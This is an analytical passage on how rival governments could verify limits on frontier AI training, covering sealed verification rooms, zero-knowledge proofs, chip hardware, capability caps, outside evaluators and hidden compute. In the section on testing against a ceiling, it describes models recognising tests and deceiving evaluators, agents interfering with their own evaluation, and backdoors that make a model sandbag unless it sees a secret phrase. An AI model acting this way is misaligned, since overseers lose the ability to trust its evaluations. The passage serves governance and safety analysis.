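A version with two encryption keys would give the verifier some power to enforce the rules. The training site would lock the finished model with one key from each side, so neither could open it alone. The verifier would release its key after the model passed its tests at the neutral centre. A developer who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have a strong reason to resolve any problems quickly. But the verifier could delay a rival's model by inventing problems, so the agreement would need a deadline and a procedure for disputes.

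One centre is easier to guard than sealed rooms at every site, and both sides can concentrate their best inspectors there. But it would hold secrets from many laboratories at once, and those secrets would have to be moved there.

Both sides must also trust the same chips. Once a factory has made an advanced chip, nobody can check its entire structure without destroying it. The two governments could jointly supervise production at an older factory, but its chips would be slower. Slower chips may be acceptable for checking samples. If they ran at a tenth of the speed of modern GPUs, 1,000 of them would need about five weeks to rerun 300 single steps of the example, instead of three and a half days. Reproducing the modern chips' rounding would take additional time.

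*Verification for International AI Governance* lists a realistic plan for the neutral centre among the work that researchers still have to do.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator run the check on its own machines without being able to lie about the result. The operator turns the calculation into a long list of equations that link its inputs, intermediate values and output. It then commits to these values in a coded form that spreads any error widely. Random tests almost certainly expose a false calculation, while added random numbers keep the answers from revealing the values. The proof is short and very quick to check, but producing it can take far more computing than the original calculation.

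Mathematical shortcuts can reduce this work. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. A checker can avoid repeating the multiplication by choosing a random list of numbers *r* and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which are very unlikely to match if *C* is wrong. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications instead of 10¹².

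The shortcut requires exact arithmetic. On a GPU, the two sides of the comparison would round differently, so even an honestly computed result could fail. Earlier proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The difference may not matter when a model answers a customer, but it matters in training because inspectors want to know whether the recorded steps took place.

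These systems have also worked only on fairly small tasks. One of them, zkLLM, proved a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one GPU. VeriLoRA proved a training step on models of up to the same size, but the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving full training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving the five-week run on the same cluster would take about 48,000 years.

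### A proposal for proving frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed proving only random samples of a run. The developer first commits to a private description of the training step, the starting weights and the data. During each step, the developer's GPUs compute fingerprints of six intermediate results per layer, and network taps fingerprint the traffic between machines.

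An auditor later chooses a step and some positions within its results. The developer reruns the step on its own GPUs and gives the numbers to a public proof program. The program confirms that they match the earlier fingerprints and that each sampled number follows from its inputs under the GPU's rounding rules. The auditor never sees the weights, the data or the description of the model, and can infer little beyond the model's rough size and number of layers.

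Sampling reduces the work of proving a step about 82,000-fold. If 1% of the entries in a large multiplication are false, a sample of 4,605 entries misses the problem with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If 0.1% are false, the same sample catches the problem 99% of the time, but if only one entry in 100,000 is false, it does so less than 5% of the time. As with random reruns, small and carefully placed changes are the hardest to catch.

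The proofs can also keep a running total of FLOP, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the declared total passes the cap. This would suit a restart well, because a government could show that a run was within its limit without revealing what the model was learning. The network taps would still be necessary, because without them a developer could commit to a run that never took place, and a proof about one run cannot rule out another on different chips.

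Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of that comes from making the calculation exactly repeatable, the only part they measured on a whole training run. On eight H100s and a model with 7 billion weights, the slowdown rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Frontier runs commonly split individual layers across several GPUs, which then have to exchange results, but the test did not include this. Settings that make this communication repeatable cut its speed by at least 64%. Some of the delay would overlap with other work, and special software might remove it, but the 10% figure could easily be too low.

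A full proof of one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving 300 steps would take almost three months and cost $4.2 million, whereas a similar number of GPUs could rerun 300 steps of the larger example model in a few days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a cheaper mixture of 10,000 very small checks, 600 medium-sized ones and ten full steps, which they estimate would cost $326,000, or about a third of 1% of a $100 million training budget.

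No one has yet produced such a proof for all the weight updates of a language model in a GPU's native arithmetic, even for a model with one million weights, which is about 400,000 times smaller than the model in the cost estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step in their plan and accept that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign it. They think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well.

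Several of those problems concern the way companies now train. The basic scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. Another problem is telling tampering apart from accidental hardware errors. A run of this size might contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors.

### Proving one token in a billion

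Inspectors at an inference site need a simpler proof, one that shows a recorded answer came from an approved model. In a small test with tiny models, proving one output token took more than a million times as long as producing it. The extra time may still be tolerable if the inspectors ask for very few proofs.

Suppose a data centre uses 0.1% of its computing for these proofs. With a million-fold overhead, it can prove one token in a billion. If the inspectors choose tokens at random after the operator has committed to its output, a cheater could expect to send about a billion false tokens before being caught. At a few bytes each, those tokens would carry a few gigabytes, less than 1% of the trillion-byte model update in the earlier example.

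This calculation leaves out the text before each token, which the proof must also cover because the model computes each token from all of it. With 10,000 preceding tokens on average, the overhead rises from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. The same 0.1% of computing is then enough to prove only one token in ten trillion, and the false tokens could carry tens of terabytes. Restoring the original sampling rate would take ten times the computing power of the whole data centre.

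Proving whole requests recovers much of the loss, because one proof covers the earlier text and the model's entire answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies zkLLM's speed to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. A hundred extra GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests were false.

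That would still allow almost five million false requests a day, which could carry about 10 GB at 2 KB each. The estimate also assumes a model with 13 billion weights. The overview expects a proof for a model 100 times larger to cost only ten times as much, but it extrapolates from much smaller models. zkLLM proves the whole-number version of a model, so its results may not match the recorded output exactly, and any tolerance for differences gives a cheater some room. Sampling makes proofs of inference look much more practical than the million-fold figure suggests, but they are not yet ready to replace recomputation.

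### Secure enclaves and the chip maker

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can run a program on data even the machine's owner cannot read. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it with a secret key installed at the factory. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check which program produced a result. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Nvidia supports it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

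This kind of checking already works between organisations that are not enemies. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect code together and run it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale now, but he does not think it is safe for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a determined great power.

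A rival would have particular reason to distrust the chip maker. If Nvidia kept copies of its chips' secret keys, or gave them to the American government, an American data centre could sign false reports about its own training. Beijing could not rule this out, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei. Taking a chip apart might not reveal tampering, because researchers have shown that they can sabotage a chip by changing how its material is chemically treated during manufacture, without altering the layout of its circuits.

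The operator may also attack its own chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that Nvidia did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A government that wanted to forge reports could practise for years on identical chips in its own laboratories. Enclaves are therefore a useful extra barrier in a restart, but neither side should rely on them alone.

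### Tamper-resistant monitors

With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), governments would trust an open design instead of a manufacturer. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant casing with a separate secure processor that checks the chip's work and enforces agreed rules. The processor could stop a run at its FLOP limit. Both governments could study the plans and inspect the factory.

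Chips could also have simpler controls. A chip with a licensing system works at full speed only while it has a valid digital licence, and the two sides could issue licences for short periods. But AI chips often break down, so a missed renewal would be weak evidence of cheating. A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a coded message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Because these controls reveal almost nothing about the work on a chip, they are easier to accept but cannot be used to check a training run.

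In 2025, the Oxford report called FlexHEG more speculative than confidential computing, and by late 2026 there was little public sign of progress towards equipment that rivals could install. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that any custom verification chip would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and deploy, and that an open international design would take longer. They were arguing for a competing method, but the Oxford report also predicts that new on-chip features will take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips. It says separate monitors elsewhere in the data centre might be ready after several months of focused work.

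### How the methods compare

| Method | Whom or what each side must trust | What the verifier learns | Cost | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's machines in a sealed room | Its own machine, the guards and simple optical parts | The verdict, plus anything that leaks | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | A complete prototype that has survived attack |
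| Prover's machines | The network taps and the limits on each task | Commitments and the size of each task | Rerunning a small sample | A way to check a secret training program |
| Joint data centre | Shared guards and jointly inspected chips | Agreed test results | A secure site that both sides build and guard | A realistic plan and chips that both can trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, a public program and the network taps | The verdict, the number of layers and the rough size | 2% to 10% of training cost (estimate by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | A proof of full training, even for a very small model |
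| Secure enclaves | The chip maker | Which program ran and its agreed result | Little new hardware, since recent chips include them | Protection against a state that owns the chips |
| FlexHEG | An open design and an inspected factory | Whether the chip kept to the rules | New equipment for every chip, and probably more than six years | Working hardware that rivals could install |

For a restart before about 2030, the sealed room looks like the most practical choice, because it needs no new chips and no breakthrough in cryptography. Its main weakness is that a short description of a training method could escape. The two sides could reduce that risk by starting with runs that use widely known methods and keeping their most valuable techniques out of approved runs until the rooms have withstood serious attempts to extract secrets.

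## Checking that progress stays within the agreed pace

A developer can report a training run honestly, pass every rerun, and still produce a model the two governments wanted to prevent. The checks described so far establish how much computing went into a run and what the chips did with it. But a model's ability also depends on the training method, and methods keep improving. To control the pace of progress, the governments would have to adjust their limits as methods improve or test the models themselves. Either approach eventually requires seeing some of the other side's research.

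### What a fixed cap permits

Suppose the rivals cap every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does. If efficiency triples each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a run at the cap in two years will achieve what would take nine times as much compute today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will achieve what would take 36 times as much.

The parties can compensate for gains in efficiency by lowering the cap. If *C* is the original cap and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a cap of *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years keeps the best permitted model at about the same level. The parties may prefer slow progress to none, in which case they would lower the cap more gradually. For example, if efficiency triples each year, lowering the cap by a third each year lets the effective size of the largest run double annually.

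| Years after setting the cap | Value of a 10²⁴ FLOP run if efficiency triples yearly | Cap that cancels this gain | Value if efficiency rises sixfold yearly | Cap that cancels this gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

As the cap falls, the rules on small clusters soon become too loose. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared would need about two years to reach the original cap. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the cap would be 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which the same cluster could reach in about three weeks. To preserve the original delay, the governments would have to register every chip.

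A common cap also depends on both sides improving at the same speed. If efficiency triples each year in one country and increases sixfold each year in the other, runs of the same size will differ in effective compute by a factor of four after two years, and no change to the shared cap will correct that.

### How fast methods are improving

The parties would need to agree on a figure for *g*, and the evidence from 2026 leaves it very uncertain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed the company's researchers. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range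 of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

METR's figure covers every source of progress, including larger runs, so it does not translate directly into *g*. As a rough illustration, suppose methods had been improving threefold a year and then sped up in the same proportion as overall progress. Then *g* would now be 3², or nine. Across METR's range, *g* would run from about 4 to 27, and the cap needed after two years would run from a seventeenth of the original to less than a seven-hundredth.

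The answer also depends on which models and dates the analyst chooses. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its own figures showed progress speeding up 1.9-fold if the change began with an earlier model, Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. IFP notes that Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, had found no recent speed-up as of August.

Much of the disagreement over pace comes from models that outsiders cannot test. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace, but the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. A rival government that tested only released models would therefore have underestimated the pace. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's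 remark that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make released models an even poorer guide to the pace of progress.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Two governments would face the same conflict, because the sealed room described earlier keeps training methods secret, while inspectors need to know how good those methods are to set the next cap.

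The two sides could partly measure gains in training efficiency with reference runs. Each side would train a small model in the sealed room until it reached a fixed score, and only the number of FLOP used would leave the room. If last year's run took 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and this year's takes 3 × 10²¹, efficiency has tripled. But either side could hold back its best method, and some methods help only in large runs, so the true gain could be greater than the measured one. It would be safer to let the cap fall at a fairly high default rate and raise it only by mutual consent, so that the cap stays tight if the two sides can't agree on the figures.

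### Testing a model against a ceiling

Plan A's capability ceiling limits ability directly, so inspectors don't have to estimate ability from the amount of computing used. They do have to test each model, after confirming that it is the right one.

The commitments in the training record solve most of this problem. When a run ends, the operator commits to the final checkpoint, and the audit of the run connects that checkpoint to the approved program and data. Inspectors load the checkpoint in the sealed room, confirm that the fingerprint matches, and run tests that the operator has not seen. Afterwards, inference sites may run only weights with the same fingerprint, and inspectors can check this by recomputation. But companies often convert a finished model to shorter numbers so that it runs faster. This changes the fingerprint, so the operator would have to register the conversion program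 and let inspectors repeat the conversion.

Testing also takes time. If there are 10,000 tasks and the trillion-weight model processes a million tokens on each, the tests need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That would take 200 GPUs about three days at the rate assumed earlier, and usually longer in practice, because generating text tends to run well below that rate. Inspectors would also want to test checkpoints during the run, because a test at the end can only show that the model has already passed the ceiling. If a round of tests takes two weeks, the operator must either pause training or continue and get results that are two weeks out of date, which is two-fifths of a five-week run.

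A company can make a finished model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better software tools or more time to work on each problem. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the model together with the best tools and the most computing that users are likely to give it.

### When a low score proves little

A test can measure ability only up to the difficulty of its hardest tasks. According to a comment in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, describes all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, meaning that the model can do nearly everything in them. A model slightly beyond the hardest tasks and a model far beyond them would then get much the same score. Inspectors would need harder, secret tasks and would have to keep replacing them. Tasks that take an expert several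 weeks are expensive to write, and few people are qualified to mark the answers.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The Indian Express reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists deception of evaluators by models as a risk. Outlook India reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating their performance. A sealed room may make the problem worse because it has no live internet connection. Inspectors would have to simulate one, and a capable model might notice.

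The developer may also want the model to fail tests. Companies now advertise high scores, but under a capability ceiling a high score could stop a valuable training run. A developer could build in a backdoor that makes the model do badly at certain tasks unless the request contains a secret phrase. Inspectors who don't know the phrase could ask ordinary questions for months without finding the ability.

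The agreement has to specify how hard inspectors may try to draw out a model's abilities. They might get the developer's best tools, a fixed number of attempts at each task, and permission to briefly train a copy of the checkpoint on worked examples. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had the ability already. The trained copy may exceed the ceiling, so both sides would have to watch its deletion.

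A model's measured ability depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A company with a quick way to recognise correct answers could run thousands of attempts, so a test that allowed only one would greatly understate what the model can do in practice.

Even extensive testing can show only that the inspectors did not find an ability, so the parties would have to stop training runs some distance below the capability ceiling. They would be wise to keep a FLOP cap as well, because a developer can train a model to hide its abilities, but doing so does not reduce the recorded number of operations.

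### Small experiments and research by AI systems

Researchers usually test a new method on small models before using it in a large run. The MIRI draft requires no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. A thousand GPUs, 1% of the example cluster, could complete about 1,300 experiments of that size a year, or far more smaller ones. Any of them might reveal a method that improves every later approved run.

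AI systems can increasingly do this work themselves. IFP divides it into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. It describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. IFP considers the evidence on taste less clear than that on engineering. It also says that full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress, for example if useful data run short or skills learned on checkable problems do not carry over to messier ones.

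Companies' own measures of the speed-up are weak evidence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, and that Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised output fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before AI systems could do all of the research. A rival government would be unlikely to accept a pace limit that depended on such surveys.

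Inspectors could measure the computing used in experiments more reliably. At a monitored site, they can add up the FLOP of every training run, however small, using the same records and reruns they use for large runs. Identifying research within inference is much harder, because an AI agent designing a training experiment reads text and writes code, just as an agent repairing a customer's website does.

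Plan A would sort inference by risk. AI systems that do AI research would run only inside the monitored research data centres. At ordinary sites, operators would have to keep logs when customers used models for dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and only models behind the frontier could run without any records. These rules would expose a large automated research programme at an ordinary site fairly well. A company could still break the work into small programming tasks and send them from many customer accounts, and inspectors would have to read many logs to connect the tasks.

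Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research, whereas IFP prefers to set thresholds. Under IFP's proposal, policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks, and would encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move computing and staff to serving customers or to safety research. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis, so inspectors have nothing to measure yet. Under either proposal, researchers can still have good ideas without using any chips.

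### Publishing the research

Plan A's solution is to make nearly all of the research public. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo lists this "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Outsiders could see code, experiments and training runs almost immediately, and anyone could buy computing time at the research data centres to experiment on unfinished models. The weights and much of the training data would stay secret, even from the researchers.

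Each research site would keep the weights and other secrets in a closed database that no human could read. An open database would hold the rest, including the code and the reasoning that AI systems write down as they work. Anyone could request material from the open database, and a public archive would receive a copy of everything that left the site. A limit of about 1 MB per second on outgoing data would give the weights some extra protection. A trillion-byte model could still leave in 12 days at that rate, so the plan also depends on people noticing weights disguised as research records.

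Public records would make a pace limit much easier to verify, because each side could see the other's methods and measure *g* directly. Inspectors would also not need to know in advance what to ask. When METR questioned several AI companies for a report on frontier risks, it had to justify each question beforehand and could not ask for a detailed description of the training process. If the records were public, a cheater would have to anticipate every analysis that anyone in the world might run, which is harder than deceiving a few overworked auditors.

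Openness would also weaken the commercial reason to race, because a company would immediately share any better method it found with its competitors. For example, a company may now work on models that reason in internal numbers, which people cannot read, because it fears a rival will do so first. With full transparency, it could see whether any rival was trying and would gain little by going first.

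But publication also helps every developer that is behind, including any hidden project. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers and auditors work inside a guarded boundary and release edited reports, and 14% if the staff cannot leave or communicate with anyone outside. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and these shares apply to its growth on a logarithmic scale, then after two years leaks alone would make a hidden project's computing 4.4 times as effective under total transparency and 1.4 times as effective under the strictest secrecy.

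The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it fears poor regulation more than hidden projects. It also hopes the agreement will keep companies from discovering many dangerous methods. That hope depends on how effective the limits on research are. If someone publishes a method that needs far less hardware, the governments can ban it at monitored sites, but people with downloaded models and a few chips can still try it.

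Because publication is irreversible and secrecy can be relaxed later, the governments have good reason to begin a restart with guarded access for both sides' auditors and publish more as confidence grows. However, a small group of auditors would miss things that thousands of outsiders might catch.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Companies have already begun to try a narrower kind of access. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, his plan begins with outside evaluators who have continuing, employee-like access to each frontier company. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Companies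 in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

Embedded evaluators would see much of what Plan A would publish but report only their conclusions and some of the evidence. Training methods would be less likely to leak, but everyone else would have to trust the evaluators' judgement and the terms of their access.

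Outside evaluators work under varying terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

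Anthropic also keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models off limits. The restriction on architecture matters for pacing because a better architecture can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. METR's staff might find that progress had sped up but be unable to determine why.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

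According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will examine models' inner workings during training, which might eventually help inspectors recognise a model that is hiding an ability.

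thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team of six has four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview and can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property.

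Even evaluators with good access may not have enough time. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

All of this access is still voluntary. The Decoder reported that Amodei had previously called for mandatory third-party tests, including tests of automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation on the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

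A domestic law would not be enough for a restart between rivals, because Beijing has no reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. China has no equivalent to offer in return. The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role during development. Each government would have to admit people the other trusted, show them unreleased models, and let them compare training methods from year to year.

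METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that outsiders can make such a comparison, since it found an acceleration that was only partly visible in public models. The study took several months and depended on the company's cooperation and records. Its range was also very wide, at 1.3 to 3 times. Evaluators with a similar measurement could warn two governments that progress had sped up, but could not settle whether it had exceeded the agreed pace by 10% or by half.

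## Hidden chips, breakout time and the response to an alarm

METR could study Anthropic's progress because Anthropic let METR's staff in. A hidden data centre would have no outside evaluators, network taps or agreed records, so a government could obey every rule at its declared sites and train a forbidden model elsewhere. Its rival therefore needs to know how many chips might be missing from the declarations and how soon they could be used to train a dangerous model.

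### Counting the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could film the production lines, count components at successive stages, and check that the factory disposes of defective parts. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would have more factories to watch.

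Chips that have left the factory are harder to count. Sales records show the first buyer, but the chips may have changed hands since. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a newsletter essay defending Plan A, says the plan would make buyers register, submit to inspections and get permission before reselling. It adds that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and show that those customers check their own buyers.

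Older records are much less reliable. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States bans from export to China.

Smugglers can deceive inspectors too. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a press investigation into smugglers who had advance notice of an inspection. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who only counted labels would have found nothing missing. Unannounced visits would help, as would having each chip sign a message with its built-in secret key, which is much harder to copy than a label.

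Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several independent sources of evidence. But the images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, not chips. An owner who spread the same 100,000 chips over 50 factories and office blocks would add less than 3 megawatts to each, and training methods that need little communication between sites could let the chips work on one model. Inspectors will probably learn more by tracking chips than by searching for buildings.

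Phones and laptops are a much smaller worry because no government could secretly use enough of them to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

### Six layers and what they have in common

Someone has to buy, install and run hidden chips, and those people may reveal what instruments miss. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, three of which depend on equipment and three on people.

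| Layer | Evidence it provides | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chip makes of its own work | A dishonest supplier or physical tampering |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | An untapped cable or a flaw in the tap |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Padding in the declared work that hides other work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team |
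| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | A team that can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Good counter-intelligence and false leads |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, and think that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. If a corrupt chip maker forged a chip's records, for example, the forgery would not change the building's power use or stop an engineer from reporting the violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues more generally for combining methods, because the strengths of one can cover the weaknesses of another.

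One verification method can make up for another's failure only where their weaknesses differ. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a successful attack on those computers could disable both. Neither collects anything at a site the inspectors don't know about. Security features might expose a hidden chip by requiring it to report its location or renew a licence, but many older chips cannot do this securely. Most of the evidence about hidden chips would therefore have to come from people, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

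Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if the same loyal team defeats all three, the combined chance may be little better than 30%.

Baker and colleagues expect the human layers to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with disinformation and noise. The same noise could also produce false reports of hidden data centres.

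### How much compute might stay hidden

In Plan A's supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's effort and the American response are competent. Commentators who say that only 0.1% might escape monitoring are citing the optimistic end of this range.

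*Introducing Plan A* instead says that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5%. It also makes a different claim, that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. China had 8% of the world's AI computing before the deal, according to the figures in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Hiding 1.5% of China's chips would therefore conceal 0.12% of the world's computing, while hiding 1.5% of the world's computing would take almost a fifth of China's stock. The supplement measures shares of world computing, so an American planner should take the second possibility seriously.

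These estimates come from a scenario, and a count based on real evidence is much less precise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers sent China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips with the combined computing power of that many H100s) through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high estimates equals about two-thirds of that total, more than 40 times the 1.5% that supposedly remains hidden.

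Inspectors under an agreement would have far better access than Epoch AI, which relied on indictments and investigative reporting for its evidence of missing chips. But owners of smuggled chips would still have a reason to hide them unless the agreement included an amnesty.

Governments have also greatly overestimated their rivals' weapons. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. By then the supposed "missile gap" had helped to justify an American build-up. An exaggerated estimate of hidden chips could likewise persuade an honest government that it had to cheat.

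A member of the MIRI team that wrote the draft treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain outside its controls. The number should fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

### How long a hidden run would take

Suppose a permitted run uses 10% of the world's computing power for three months. A cheater with a hidden 1.5% would need 20 months to do the same number of operations, because 10 × 3 = 1.5 × 20. The table extends the calculation to smaller hidden shares and better training methods. At the rate used earlier, training methods become three times as efficient in one year and nine times as efficient in two.

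| Hidden share of world computing | Original methods | Methods three times as efficient | Methods nine times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 20 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 0.75% | 40 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 25 years | 8 years | 3 years |

A cheater gains little at first by waiting for better methods. Waiting a year and then training for seven months would finish the run only about a month earlier than starting at once. But a project that begins two years into the deal could need only two months if it has the new methods. Under the leakage estimates given earlier, the 20-month run would take about four and a half months after two years of fully public research, and more than 14 months after two years of the strictest secrecy.

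A cheater that steals the permitted model's weights doesn't have to repeat the training run and needs hidden chips only to improve the model. If the improvement takes a tenth as much computing as the original run, a hidden 1.5% of the chips could finish it in two months without better methods.

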